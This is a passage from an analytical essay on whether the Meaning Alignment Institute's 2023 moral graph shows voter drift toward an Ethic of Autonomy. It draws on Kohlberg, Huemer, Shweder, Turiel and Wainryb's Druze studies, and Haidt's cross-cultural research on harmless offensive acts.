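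Her earlier reason, concern for herself, belongs to Autonomy, and her appeal to the Bible belongs to Divinity. Her concern for other people's feelings also belongs to Autonomy, which covers the well-being of any individual, so she did not move entirely from one ethic to the other. On balance, though, the change runs from Autonomy to Divinity. It also has the form of a value upgrade as the researchers define one, since she learned to choose in a new way and regarded the old way as something she had outgrown. Hers is the only change of values in their paper that comes from a person who had lived through it; GPT-4 wrote the story about astronomy.

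The graph has no arrow for her change. The interview produced a card for the value she holds now but none for the one she gave up. The chatbot remarked that she seemed to value maturing and reflecting, but neither appears on her card, "Religious Adherence".

Klingefjord and his co-authors suggest that real stories from participants' chats might eventually replace the generated ones. In a graph built that way, her interview would have supplied a possible arrow from self-concern to faith, for others to judge. One interview can't show which direction is more common, and other participants may have told the chatbot that they left a strict church and were glad they did. Coding every account of such a change, in either direction, in the 500 transcripts would give a second measure of drift that didn't depend on which stories GPT-4 generated.

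### Informed choice, mentors and critical thinking

"Informed Autonomy" rose to the top of the abortion scenario as more votes came in, but its rise can't go into the table, even though it looks like the plainest evidence of a drift. The card's title puts it under Autonomy, but titles are a poor guide to what a card contains. More importantly, Klingefjord and colleagues, in describing the rise, name no value that voters judged less wise than this one, so the rise doesn't show where the arrows began. If the arrows came from cards about following a church's teaching, they are moves toward Autonomy. If they came from cards about freedom of choice, voters were saying that an informed choice is better than an uninformed one, and both ends of the arrow belong to the same ethic.

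Participants who had had or considered an abortion did not all arrive at the same value. Their 60 conversations produced 20 different values, and about 47 led to a card other than "Informed Autonomy". The woman who turned to the Bible had said she would have had an abortion, so her conversation may well be one of the 60.

The Meaning Alignment Institute described another upgrade for users who face several viewpoints. Participants thought it wiser to help such a person find mentors, or explore the options with ChatGPT, than to present the viewpoints as bullet points. They thought it wiser still to help the person think critically about the viewpoints and apply their own critiques.

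The step from mentors to critical thinking looks like a move from Community to Autonomy, from learning from one's elders to judging for oneself. Some criteria that real participants gave in the abortion scenario make this less certain. One is whether the adviser can help the person find people with more wisdom and life experience who can help them "get perspective". Another is whether the person has opportunities to see their life through the eyes of someone older. Both imply respect for age, but the older people are there to help the person reach their own view, not to be obeyed. A coder could put the mentors under either ethic.

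If mentors belong to Community, the earlier step moved away from Autonomy, because a list of viewpoints leaves users to choose by themselves. In that case the chain leaves Autonomy once and returns once, which adds nothing to the net drift. Citing only the second half would make the chain look like evidence of a trend toward Autonomy.

Counting edges also misses changes made during the interview, as the mentor criteria show. Klingefjord and colleagues trace the criteria about older and wiser people to a rule that the girl should follow her religious leader's word. The rule clearly appeals to religious authority, but the criteria don't mention religion. Net drift can't capture this kind of change because it happens before there are two cards to compare. Coders could measure it only by comparing each participant's opening message with the finished card.

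Two more upgrades are easier to classify. Participants judged it wiser to help someone confused about a choice engage with the confusion than to help them just follow their intuition. They also judged it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of viewpoints. Both changes concern how a person makes up their mind, so all the values involved belong to Autonomy.

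### A pair with no arrow

The parenting scenario also produced a value about fostering a healthy family environment. This value belongs to Community if its card is about the family's welfare, but not if the card is mainly about the child's happiness. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, participants agreed that this value and igniting curiosity were both important and that neither was better. No further value explained when each should come first.

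This counts somewhat against a strong drift. If voters automatically preferred an individual's interests to a group's, they should have judged the move from family environment to curiosity to be a gain, and apparently they did not. But the researchers give no vote counts for the pair, and the shift in focus they discuss is from curiosity to the family environment, which leads away from Autonomy. It would be useful to know whether voters ever read a story in which someone who cared about the family as a whole came to care more about a child's curiosity.

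A study of drift therefore needs the pairs that failed as well as the ones that became edges. Suppose 50 stories move toward Autonomy and voters accept 30, while 12 move away and voters accept 10. The graph would show 30 moves toward Autonomy and 10 away, for a net drift of 0.5. Yet voters would have accepted 60% of the moves toward Autonomy and 83% of the moves away from it. The drift toward Autonomy would come from the choice of stories, despite the voters' preference for moves away from it.

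### What the examples add up to

The six published changes with a known starting point can be coded in two ways. One follows the reasons given in the wording, and the other goes by the general theme:

| Published change | Following the stated reasons | Going by the theme |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline to curiosity | Autonomy to Autonomy (doubtful) | Community to Autonomy |
| Religious adherence to faith-anchored growth | Divinity to Divinity (doubtful) | Divinity to Autonomy |
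| Listing viewpoints to finding mentors | Autonomy to Autonomy (doubtful) | Autonomy to Community |
| Finding mentors to thinking critically | Autonomy to Autonomy (doubtful) | Community to Autonomy |
| Listing viewpoints to articulating one's own understanding | Autonomy to Autonomy | Autonomy to Autonomy |
| Following intuition to engaging with confusion | Autonomy to Autonomy | Autonomy to Autonomy |

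In the middle column no change enters or leaves Autonomy, so there is no drift to calculate. In the right-hand column three changes move toward Autonomy and one moves away, for a net drift of 0.5. A coder who treated a list of viewpoints as a format that belongs to no ethic would drop the one change away from Autonomy and get the maximum score of 1. With so few cases, the score depends on the coding rule. The three-to-one split could also easily arise by chance, since four tosses of a fair coin give at least three heads 5 times in 16.

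More examples like these would not help much, because the researchers chose them to illustrate the method and would naturally pick changes that readers were likely to recognise as gains in wisdom. Still, none of the six leads from personal choice to duty or sacred law, and the one person who described such a change was talking about her own life. That is enough reason to test for a drift, but it is little evidence about the other edges in the graph.

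### Two meanings of 89%

A drift would be harder to blame on one group outvoting another if the people whose values lost came to prefer the winners. The 89% figure doesn't show whether they did, because the survey asked only about fairness. Klingefjord and colleagues use the figure for people who thought their card's position was fair, but in an appendix they also use it for people who preferred the winning card to their own.

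The researchers conclude from the supposed preference that most people who began with an ideological answer were impressed by the winning value in their branch. They also suggest that people could check the moral reasoning of a system more advanced than themselves, based on the claim that participants endorsed wiser values in retrospect.

Survey participants compared their card only with its neighbours, but the winner of a branch may be several arrows away. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card might have accepted a neighbouring card about prayer and reflection but rejected "Faith-anchored personal growth". The researchers do not report her answer.

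An average over all participants can also hide a small group that disagrees. If all 500 people answered, 55 of them (11%) did not call their card's position fair. That group could include every participant whose card was about obedience to God. A breakdown by ethic would show whether people with Community and Divinity cards were as satisfied as everyone else. Also asking those people which of the two values they would now base their choices on would show whether they had been persuaded.

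### The released data

The Meaning Alignment Institute announced in 2023 that it was releasing a visual explorer for the moral graph and open data about the participants, their experience and their contributions. It said its code repository held an export of the graph and a schema describing how the data are organised. It is uncertain whether the export is still available in a usable form.

The underlying data should allow more than a count. The institute searched its records for cases where a Republican and a Democrat agreed on a third value, so the records must link votes to party affiliation. A researcher could therefore calculate the drift separately for each party and see whether one party's votes account for most of it. The data would be more useful if they also included the stories that voters rejected and the direction in which each story ran.

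A later project page on the funding site Manifund included a promise of an open "wisdom alignment dataset", a trained model and an academic paper within four to six months. The dataset would help with this question only if it kept people's judgements on pairs of values, because the claimed drift is in what voters endorse.

No study appears to have coded the 2023 graph by the three ethics, and neither of the team's accounts of the trial sorts its edges by a comparable scheme. The autonomy drift is therefore a hypothesis, and any explanation of it assumes that it exists. Two coders with the text of the 85 cards and a list of the edges could probably run a first test in a few days.

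## The view that a move toward autonomy is moral learning

If a count of the 2023 graph showed a drift toward Autonomy, the explanation most favourable to MGE would be that voters had recognised real improvements. Several psychologists and philosophers have argued that people, or whole societies, learn something when they rely less on obedience and sacred rules and give more weight to the claims of individuals. None of them was writing about moral graphs, and they disagree about how the learning happens, so an edge that fits one account may not fit another.

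### Kohlberg's levels

Lawrence Kohlberg did more than anyone else to make moral development a subject for psychologists. He gave 84 adolescent boys moral dilemmas and studied how they reasoned. In the best known, a man named Heinz can't afford the drug that would save his dying wife and has to decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg cared more about a boy's reasons than his answer, and he sorted those reasons into six stages on three levels. *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* (Snarey and Samuelson, 2014) describes the stages in full. The answers about Heinz here are invented.

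| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | "No, he'd go to prison." |
| Pre-conventional | 2 | Serving one's own interests, often through fair exchange | "Yes, he needs her at home." |
| Conventional | 3 | Being a good husband, son or friend in the eyes of others | "Yes, any loving husband would." |
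| Conventional | 4 | Doing one's duty and upholding the social order | "No, society depends on people keeping the law." |
| Post-conventional | 5 | Respecting rights that come before any society's rules | "Yes, her right to live outweighs a right to property." |
| Post-conventional | 6 | Following universal principles that treat every person as an end | "Yes, and he should do the same for a stranger." |

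A later stage is not automatically a better one, since people also acquire bad habits as they age. Kohlberg had two reasons for thinking his later stages were improvements. The first, a psychological one, was that people move to a new stage when their old way of reasoning fails them. A boy who thinks only in terms of fair exchange can't explain why he should stand by a friend who has nothing to offer in return. Loyalty solves that problem, but it doesn't help him when two loyalties conflict. Each level takes in more than the last. People first consider only their own point of view, then those of other people and the group, and finally principles that could hold for anyone.

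His other reason was philosophical. *Social Hierarchy as Moral Question* (Carr, 2021) quotes a 1971 essay in which Kohlberg looked for a principle that could guide anyone's choices "without conflict or inconsistency". Loyalty would fail this test, for example, because it requires soldiers on opposite sides to kill each other. Kohlberg concluded that only justice passes, and by justice he meant treating persons as morally equal.

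Students tend to agree with Kohlberg's ranking. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements typical of the different stages by moral sophistication. Individual answers varied widely, but the order that best fitted them ran from Kohlberg's lowest stage to his highest. The task was close to the MGE vote and has the same weakness. Students may rate an abstract statement as more sophisticated because their schooling rewards abstraction, and their agreement can't show that the statement is a better guide to action.

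Kohlberg's levels do not lead steadily toward Autonomy as Shweder and Jensen define it. Most pre-conventional reasoning falls under Autonomy because it appeals to the individual's interests, such as avoiding punishment or gaining an advantage. Conventional reasoning is mostly Community, and post-conventional reasoning about rights is Autonomy again. Someone who grows out of selfishness into loyalty therefore moves away from Autonomy. The woman in the abortion interview described a similar change when she spoke of outgrowing her self-concern. Kohlberg might well have called that growth, although it would be a move away from Autonomy when net drift is calculated. To test his theory on the graph, coders have to separate self-interest from rights, which Jensen's subcategories allow.

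Kohlberg's theory does not tie the Ethic of Divinity to any one level of moral reasoning. One believer obeys God for fear of hell, another because the congregation expects it, and a third because every person bears God's image. Kohlberg could place these reasons on three different levels. His theory therefore supports moving away from poor reasons for valuing sanctity, but not, in general, from sanctity itself.

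### What Snarey found missing

Kohlberg claimed that people everywhere pass through the stages in the same order, though not everyone reaches the top. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, theorists of his school think that trial and error in social life produces similar patterns of reasoning even in people with very different upbringings. If so, the sequence does not depend on the teaching of any one culture.

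John Snarey reviewed the cross-cultural evidence in 1985 and largely confirmed the sequence. He and Samuelson report that researchers had found the first four stages in virtually all cultural groups, and principled reasoning, Kohlberg's top level, to some degree in every complex society with an elaborate education system, including India, Japan and Taiwan. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, also concluded that the criteria for a strict stage model hold universally. These findings make it hard to argue that the stages describe only American boys, but the link with schooling means that the top level may partly reflect a style of argument that people learn in class.

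Snarey also found that the top stages in Kohlberg's theory and scoring manual left out genuine ethical principles that people in non-Western groups put forward, including communal ones. Suppose someone says Heinz should take the drug because a village has to share whatever its members need to live, and that this holds for every village, including those of its enemies. The speaker has a principle that applies to everyone and can use it to criticise existing law. But a scorer whose manual illustrates the top level only with individual rights may take this as an appeal to the group and score it as conventional. The highest stages would then look individualistic partly because the manual limited what scorers could recognise. Shweder went further and accused Kohlberg of mistaking a Western ideal for a universal endpoint.

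With Snarey's correction, the theory still implies that moral reasoning can improve, but not that improvement ends in Autonomy. A person might at first obey the elders without question and later defend sharing land as something owed to every member. That person has reached a principle without leaving the Ethic of Community, so the edge representing the change would not add to a drift toward autonomy.

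Kohlberg's term "autonomous" can be confused with Shweder and Jensen's Autonomy. He took the word from Jean Piaget, who contrasted children's early respect for authority with a later morality of mutual respect and cooperation among equals. In this tradition, the word describes how people arrive at a moral view, while Shweder and Jensen's term describes what people's reasons are about. A nun who has examined her faith for years before taking a vow of obedience has thought for herself, but her reasons belong to Divinity. If the wiser cards in the graph mostly add reflection, voters may have rewarded the way people think without preferring individual interests to duty or God.

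### Huemer's argument from history

The philosopher Michael Huemer looks for moral learning in the history of whole societies, rather than within a single life as Kohlberg did. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), he observes that over the past few centuries moral views in many societies have shifted in the same direction on many separate issues. These societies abolished slavery, gave women the vote and stopped torturing suspects. He calls this direction liberal, meaning toward recognising the equal moral standing of persons, respecting the dignity of individuals and opposing needless violence and coercion.

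Huemer then argues that the usual rival explanations fail. Human genes have not changed fast enough to account for the shift. Chance would not have moved views on so many issues in the same direction. Saying that the cultures changed only restates what needs explaining. He concludes that liberal values are true and that people can gradually come to see this despite their biases. As a moral realist, he thinks moral truths hold whatever anyone believes. On this account, Americans who endorse a move from obedience to individual choice may be seeing the same truth that earlier reformers saw.

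In a reply, *Explaining Historical Moral Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Jeroen Hopster argues that the same history makes better sense without such truths. Societies influence how children are raised in other societies, adopt similar technologies and economies, and face similar problems of cooperation as they become more connected. They also learn from past disasters and notice inconsistencies in their own views. Nathan Cofnas, in *A Debunking Explanation for Moral Progress* (2020), adds that many people gain personally from liberal values, and that safe and prosperous societies encourage empathy. He argues that neither process tracks moral truth.

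The societies' agreement is better evidence of moral learning if they reached it independently. If twenty students who have never met give the same answer to a hard problem, their agreement is good evidence that the answer is right. It is much weaker evidence if most of them copied from two or three others. Empires, missionaries, trade and broadcasting have linked most of the world's societies for centuries, so the societies were not independent. Huemer can reply that people choose which ideas to copy, but he then has to show that they chose liberal ideas because those ideas were true, and not because the countries that held them were rich or powerful.

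Of Hopster's alternative explanations, imitation and convenience would count against the learning view, but others are compatible with it. A man who demands free speech for himself and realises that he has no good reason to deny it to his neighbour has learned something, whether or not moral truths exist independently of people. So has a country that gives up religious persecution after seeing its effects. The MGE definition of "wiser" requires only improvements of this kind, so defenders of MGE do not need Huemer's realism.

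Even if Huemer is right about the trend, he describes changes in practices, and these can happen without people changing which of the three ethics they reason from. Many abolitionists opposed slavery because they believed that God had made all people of one blood. They reached a liberal verdict for reasons that a coder would put under Divinity. The history of a society's laws therefore can't show whether its people began to reason from a different ethic. Survey data on values come closer to showing this, though they too record opinions more often than reasons.

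### When people stop condemning harmless acts

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell make a narrower claim in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They describe several kinds of moral improvement, including "proper demoralization", in which people stop treating as immoral something that was never wrong. Their examples include premarital sex and homosexuality.

Supporters of this view start from the burdens a moral rule imposes. People who break it feel guilt or hide what they do, and others shun or punish them. People who keep it give up things they want. These burdens may be justified if the rule protects someone. If the forbidden act harms no one and violates no one's rights, people bear them for nothing and are better off without the rule. Many rules in the Ethic of Divinity are open to this criticism, so some moves from sanctity to Autonomy would be real gains.

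The word "proper" limits the claim, so a shorter list of prohibitions is not in itself a sign of wisdom. Buchanan and Powell do not call it progress when people stop condemning something that really is wrong. They also recognise progress in the opposite direction, when people begin to condemn a wrong they used to accept, such as sexual harassment.

It is hard to decide which acts are harmless. A believer may think that an act injures a soul, and Turiel and Shweder disagreed about this kind of unseen harm in the case of Bhubaneswar. Buchanan and Powell could answer that there is no good evidence for the injury, but then a person who drops the rule has corrected a belief about the world and not yet upgraded their values. Other people condemn an act as degrading while agreeing that it hurts nobody, as many did when Haidt's team asked them about the family that ate its dog. They reject the premise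 that a wrong needs a victim. The argument will convince someone who accepts that premise, but it gives a defender of sanctity no independent reason to accept the premise.

The argument also applies to little in the published part of the graph. The trial's main question about sanctity concerned abortion, and nobody can call abortion harmless without first settling what its opponents dispute. In the move from "Religious Adherence" to "Faith-anchored personal growth", voters did not declare any forbidden act permissible. Buchanan and Powell's argument would better fit an edge that led away from shame about something like a mixed marriage, where objectors can name no one who is worse off.

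### The Druze study

Turiel and Wainryb offer the most direct evidence, because they asked people who live under strict duties what they think of those duties. They also view development differently from Kohlberg. Turiel and Banas (2020), in *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments*, reject his general stages because even young children judge harm separately from rules. On this account, a woman who defers to her husband is not necessarily at an earlier stage than one who does not. She may already think the arrangement is unfair and have other reasons for going along with it.

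Wainryb and Turiel (1994) tested this in two studies in Israel, reported in *Dominance, Subordination, and Concepts of Personal Entitlements in Cultural Contexts*. The first compared 88 Druze and Jewish males, both adolescents (average age about 17) and adults (about 34). The second involved three groups of Druze girls and women, with average ages of about 12, 17 and 38. Israel's Druze live in fairly isolated villages where parents arrange marriages, and a husband can divorce easily but a wife can't.

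Participants heard about family disagreements over work, education, chores, friends and leisure. In one story, a woman wants to attend a class, but her husband objects that it is a waste of time. In the paired story, the husband wants to attend and the wife objects. Other pairs of stories involved fathers with their sons or daughters. Participants said who should decide and why.

Turiel's *The Culture of Morality* (2002) gives the fullest account of the answers. Most Druze of both sexes thought that the man should get his way in both versions. They cited roles, hierarchy and mutual dependence when the man objected to the woman's class, but mainly his freedom to choose when she objected to his. They also thought that sons should make their own choices even against a father's wishes. Almost all the secular Jewish participants said that a wife should decide for herself, and most said the same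 of a daughter. The two communities did not differ on the choices of husbands and fathers.

The Druze participants therefore had an Ethic of Autonomy and applied it mostly to men. This counts against the idea that personal choice is a foreign value in such communities. A coder would have found an Ethic of Community from the answers about wives alone, and an Ethic of Autonomy from those about husbands alone.

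Participants also accepted practices without approving of them. According to Turiel and Banas, over 80% of the adolescent and adult Druze females judged the practices of male dominance unfair and in need of change. They attributed a wife's deference as much to fear of the consequences as to her role. In later research, Turiel and Wainryb asked about a wife who wants to speak at a public meeting, which her husband opposes because he thinks it would shame the family. Most participants said both that she should not speak and that he should not stop her.

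Some of those who benefited saw the unfairness too. In another Druze study, Turiel and his colleagues asked males and females about someone who takes a job in another town or rents a flat to live alone. Most of the adults and about 40% of the adolescents considered it unfair to restrict women more than men. One 14-year-old boy said that girls would naturally want equal rights, but "this is better for me, this is better for men."

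These answers support an argument about consent. If people obey a rule out of fear, their obedience does not show that they think it wise. When researchers ask the people who bear the burden, most call it unfair. They might therefore welcome a move from one-sided duty toward equal choice as a gain by their own standards.

Carr's study of 60 men in rural Lebanon suggests that the people at the top might have to learn to extend equality to those below them. She presented the men with five everyday disagreements between men and women and one between two men. They strongly favoured equality between men and gave moral reasons for it. In family matters they claimed to treat men and women equally, but they were more willing to compromise on women's rights than on men's. Where they defended inequality at work, they appealed to different social roles or to biology. A man who reasons like this already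 accepts equality between men. He could extend it to his wife or a female colleague by correcting his beliefs about women, without adopting a new ethic.

### Complaints that stay within the older ethics

Cultural psychologists interpret complaints from subordinates differently. Usha Menon and Shweder studied Hindu women in Bhubaneswar who complained loudly, worked slowly and withheld advice when they felt unappreciated. Wainryb reports that Menon and Shweder saw these as the ordinary tactics of confident women who uphold a moral order that ranks chastity, duty and self-discipline high, and liberty and social equality low. She objects that Menon and Shweder never say what would count as real opposition. She points out that women in traditional societies have run away from arranged marriages, hidden money and risked beatings or death, acts that are hard to dismiss as mere complaining.

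Other research in Israel shows both protest and acceptance. Halabi, in *The Faith, the Honor of Women, the Land*, argues that Druze women accept a double standard about sex, giving up sexual freedom in return for higher education and prestige. *Female subordination in the Arab-Israeli community* describes a survey of adolescents in which girls opposed restrictions on women more than boys did, yet both sexes strongly supported the code of female honour and chastity. So a woman can reject the way her community enforces a value and still hold it.

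Judging an arrangement unfair also doesn't settle what should replace it. One Druze woman told the researchers that she had a job, children and a home to look after, while her husband came back from work to find everything ready. He could remedy this by doing his share, which would give him more duty as well as giving her more freedom. A Bedouin woman quoted by Turiel condemned polygamy because the Prophet allowed it only to men who treat their wives fairly, and she thought no man could. She used religious authority against a male privilege. A coder would find Community reasons in the remedy for the first complaint and Divinity reasons in the second complaint. Both women also appealed to fairness between individuals, which is an autonomy reason, but neither had to abandon duty or faith to object.

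Wainryb extends the argument to people who do not complain at all. She notes that some of Mauritania's slaves could not imagine a world in which everyone was free, so their silence did not prove consent. This is plausible for people who have never known an alternative. But if complaints show that people reject a duty, and the absence of complaints shows only how thoroughly power has shaped them, then neither could count in the duty's favour. The Druze findings are persuasive because the women said that the arrangement was unfair, so Wainryb and Turiel did not have to interpret silence.

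Even their testimony supports equality more strongly than it supports Autonomy as the wiser ethic. In Science News' *Morality Play*, the psychologist Shinobu Kitayama objects that autonomy is a main goal of development only in some societies and "shouldn't be regarded as an inherently superior value". Someone could accept this and still think that wives should have as much freedom as their husbands.

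The argument is even harder to apply to the 2023 trial. Few of the American voters are likely to have lived under rules like those of a Druze village. In the parenting scenario, the person under authority is a child, and children could not vote. An adult who judges that someone has grown wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity is not testifying as a subordinate, so that judgement may be good but needs other support.

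### What an upgrade has to keep

MGE's definition of "wiser" sets a demanding test for any move toward Autonomy. Even if the old value had faults, the new one counts as wiser only if it also serves the purpose the old one served.

In an invented case, a daughter's family expects her to look after her parents. Her card lists three things she attends to: help that her parents need but won't ask for, whether her siblings are doing more than their share, and her father's permission before she makes plans. All three concern her place in the family and belong to Community. Two different stories might start from this card.

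- In one, she adopts "Following my own path" and attends to work that absorbs her, to choices she makes out of fear, and to chances to live on her own terms.
- In the other, she adopts "Giving care freely". She still watches for help that her parents won't ask for and for an unfair division of the work, but she replaces her father's permission with her own agreement.

The move to "Following my own path" raises the autonomy share of her criteria from zero to one, the largest possible increase, while the move to "Giving care freely" raises it by only a third. Yet the second move is a much better candidate for an upgrade, because with the new card she can do without her father's permission and still look after her parents. If she follows her own path, nobody is watching for when her parents need help they won't ask for. Klingefjord and his co-authors would have to call that move a shift in focus,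 even if she is happy with the result.

Dropping a rule because the act it prohibited was harmless has to meet the same requirement. Buchanan and Powell may be right that the prohibition protected nobody, but people who kept it may have cared about modesty, or about treating sex as more than recreation. If the new card accounts for these concerns where they still matter, the change could be a gain by MGE's standard. A card that mentions only personal preference would not show that anyone had understood what the rule meant to those who kept it.

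In the trial, GPT-4's notes on each pair of cards covered part of this check, but voters read a story told by someone already convinced. To test an edge from duty to choice, researchers could show both cards to people who still live by the duty, before they read any story, and ask what the new card leaves out. If daughters caring for their parents can think of nothing important, that is good evidence that the new value preserves what mattered in the old one. If they keep mentioning help that nobody asks for, the voters who endorsed the change have overlooked something the daughters know.

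## The view that the drift shows the culture of the people asked

Whether voters endorse an upgrade toward Autonomy might depend more on who they are than on which value is wiser. Daughters who look after their parents, for example, may judge an upgrade differently from voters who have never had to. Shweder similarly objected that Kohlberg's highest moral stages looked like the convictions of Western liberals.

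### "Liberalism as Destiny"

In "Liberalism as Destiny", his 1982 review of a volume of Kohlberg's essays, Shweder objected that Western liberals already hold the principles of rights and justice at the top of Kohlberg's scale, while people whose deepest convictions concern duty or sanctity seem to have stopped halfway.

Campbell and Christopher (1996), in *Moral Development Theory*, trace this endpoint to Immanuel Kant, who held that moral action means following formal rules out of duty and has nothing to do with pursuing personal goals. Kohlberg and Turiel took their idea of a moral rule from him. A researcher who starts from Kant's definition will find that people become more moral as their reasons become more like Kant's.

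Anthropologists and Kohlberg agree that moral talk has a structure. They disagree about where that structure comes from, as Edwards points out in *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of "Ethical Discourse"*. Anthropologists usually regard it as the product of a culture, while Kohlberg thought that people work it out by reasoning about their dealings with others. If the anthropologists are right, a crowd's agreement that one value improves on another may only show that its members grew up with the same ranking of values.

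Kohlberg argues that only justice can guide choices without conflict, but he assumes that a sound morality contains no conflicts. If several things are worth wanting and people can't have all of them in full, then morality does contain conflicts. Someone who avoids them by keeping only one principle has dropped the other goods without showing that they were worth less.

### Several goods that compete

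Shweder believes there are several moral goods. In an interview, *Robust Cultural Pluralism* (Shweder and Power, 2013), he describes the three ethics as clusters of such goods and adds that an illiberal custom, for example in relations between men and women or parents and children, is not necessarily immoral. In *Shouting at the Hebrews* (Shweder, 2009), he makes the same point by borrowing the philosopher John Gray's phrase that an illiberal way of life can embody "authentic varieties of human flourishing".

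His research on sleeping arrangements shows how such goods compete. In an essay for *Items & Issues* (2000), he recalls that he and his colleagues recorded who slept beside whom on one night in 160 families in Bhubaneswar. They found no fixed pattern. One father slept with his six-year-old daughter while his wife slept with the two younger children. Another slept alone while his wife shared a bed with two daughters and a small son. But a few local ideas about what was good and efficient explained most of the choices: avoiding incest, protecting the vulnerable, guarding female chastity and respecting superiors.

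An American couple who put their baby in a separate room keep some privacy for their marriage and teach the child to sleep alone, but nobody is beside the child at night. The Bhubaneswar families provide that company and give up much of the privacy. Each can understand what the other gains, and no sleeping arrangement provides everything they both value.

Shweder's pluralism extends this to whole ways of life. A society that lets young adults choose their own work, home and spouse gives them a freedom their grandparents lacked, but it may also leave those grandparents living alone. Haidt (2008) says that changing societies sometimes gain moral insights and sometimes lose them. A person who moves from valuing duty to valuing choice may likewise gain one good and lose another, without becoming wiser overall.

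A pluralist can still accept many upgrades. People can get better at seeing what they owe a parent, or at telling devotion from fear of hell, and these are improvements by the standards of the ethic they already hold. A pluralist would also expect some pairs of values to have no arrow between them, like curiosity and a healthy family environment in the 2023 trial. But a pluralist doubts that a more comprehensive value always exists to settle such pairs, and that arrows from one ethic to another should all point the same way.

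Shweder also objects to ranking cultures by how closely they resemble the modern West. One difficulty is that Western countries disagree with each other, and his example is genital cutting. By his account, people in Germany and much of Europe tend to think that customary male and female circumcision are morally equivalent and that the law should forbid both. People in Sierra Leone tend to agree that they are equivalent, but would permit both. Americans permit the custom for boys and forbid it for girls. On equivalence, Germans are closer to Sierra Leoneans than to Americans, so anyone ranking cultures this way would first have to choose which Western country to measure from.

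### Why this is not "anything goes"

Shweder rejects the relativist view that a custom is right wherever people accept it, which leaves no grounds for criticising an accepted custom. In *Items & Issues* he writes that the idea of culture is not a theory of the good, and does not imply that what people desire is truly desirable or that what they think valuable has value. He accepts that tyrants may misuse the word "culture" to excuse repression, and he thinks that valid social criticism remains possible.

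He also separates what people value from what they do. In his view, behaviour results from both preferences and constraints. For example, a researcher has to check whether a family has enough rooms before explaining its sleeping arrangements by its values. In these terms, the fear that led many Druze women to give way to their husbands was a constraint, not a preference.

Shweder also accepts that people everywhere have much in common. He cites the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who argues that all languages have words for thinking, knowing, wanting, feeling and judging things good or bad. In his view, researchers can't study differences without assuming many similarities.

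His position still has a weak point, because he needs a way to tell real goods from things that people merely desire, and the terminal goods on which he bases the three ethics are those that seem obviously good to the people who appeal to them. A critic can ask why what seems obviously good to people in Bhubaneswar should count for more than what seems obviously good to a tyrant. But the doubt about the moral graph doesn't depend on an answer, because it requires only that nobody has yet shown that Autonomy outranks the other two ethics.

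### Harmless acts in three cities

Cultures might share one morality and differ only in their beliefs about what causes harm, as Turiel argued about Bhubaneswar. If so, people who agree that an act is harmless should also agree that it is permissible. Haidt, Koller and Dias tested this in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993). They interviewed 180 adults aged 19 to 26 and 180 children aged 10 to 12 in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. In each city, they interviewed 30 richer and 30 poorer people from each age group.

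Besides the dog story, the adults heard about a woman who cuts up an old national flag to clean her bathroom, a son who breaks a promise to visit his mother's grave, a brother and sister who kiss passionately in secret, and a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. After each story, the interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the participant, whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be all right for a foreign country to have such a custom. The table gives the adults' answers, averaged over the five stories. The richer groups were all university students.

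| Adults | Would stop or punish the person | Would call the custom wrong in another country | Gave an autonomy reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 63% | 70% | 15% |
| Recife, richer | 35% | 26% | 37% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 57% | 64% | 23% |
| Porto Alegre, richer | 34% | 29% | 39% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 63% | 63% | 16% |
| Philadelphia, richer | 19% | 14% | 59% |

The widest gaps are between two groups from the same part of Philadelphia. The interviewers found the richer adults, who were students, on the main walkway of the University of Pennsylvania and the poorer ones outside a McDonald's in the surrounding district. Half of the poorer group would have stopped or punished the woman with the flag, compared with none of the students. The city made little difference overall among adults, but it mattered more among children, who condemned the acts most in Recife.

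Different beliefs about harm do not explain this. Haidt and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the cases in which a participant had said that the act was offensive but hurt nobody. In Philadelphia, 78% of the poorer group's answers in those cases favoured stopping or punishing the person, compared with 16% of the students'.

The students said the acts would bother them in 65% of cases, slightly more than the 61% among the poorer adults of Recife. But they did not treat their discomfort as grounds for condemning anyone. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whether an act bothered people predicted their judgement better than whether they saw a victim. In the most permissive groups, whether they saw a victim was the better predictor. So people who reacted the same way to the same story disagreed about whether that reaction was a moral reason.

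Kurt Gray and his colleagues hold that people condemn an act only when they perceive a victim. According to Waldron (2022), in *Can Moral Psychology Resolve Public Conflicts in Christian Morality?*, they think that bizarre scenarios trigger disgust without showing that purity is a separate moral concern. This is a fair criticism of the chicken story, but it is less convincing for the flag story, which produced a wide gap in Philadelphia without involving sex or strange food.

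About a third of the adults' justifications in the study fell outside the three ethics. Haidt's team put these in two added categories, one for people who simply restated the rule, such as "Because it's wrong to eat your dog", and one for answers they could not code. Restating the rule was far more common among the poorer adults than among the students. Someone who thinks a rule needs no further reason may be hard to represent on a values card, which consists of such reasons.

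The differences between rich and poor may not be due to money. In Philadelphia the students were white and came from Jewish, Protestant and Catholic families, while the poorer adults were Black and mostly Baptist. In Porto Alegre everyone interviewed was white and almost everyone was Catholic, yet the gap between classes remained. Schooling may explain much of that gap. The poorer adults in Porto Alegre, many of them maids and gardeners in the students' homes, had on average fewer than eight years of schooling.

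### Whether helping is optional

Few upgrades in a moral graph involve acts as unusual as the one in the chicken example, so evidence about ordinary kindness is more relevant. In *Perceptions of social responsibilities in India and in the United States*, Miller, Bersoff and Harwood (1990) asked 400 Indian and American adults and children about someone who fails to help a person in need. The need was life-threatening, moderately serious or minor, and the relationship between the two people also varied. According to Haidt and colleagues' summary, the Americans treated helping friends and strangers as a personal choice in a variety of situations, while almost all the Indians saw it as a moral obligation.

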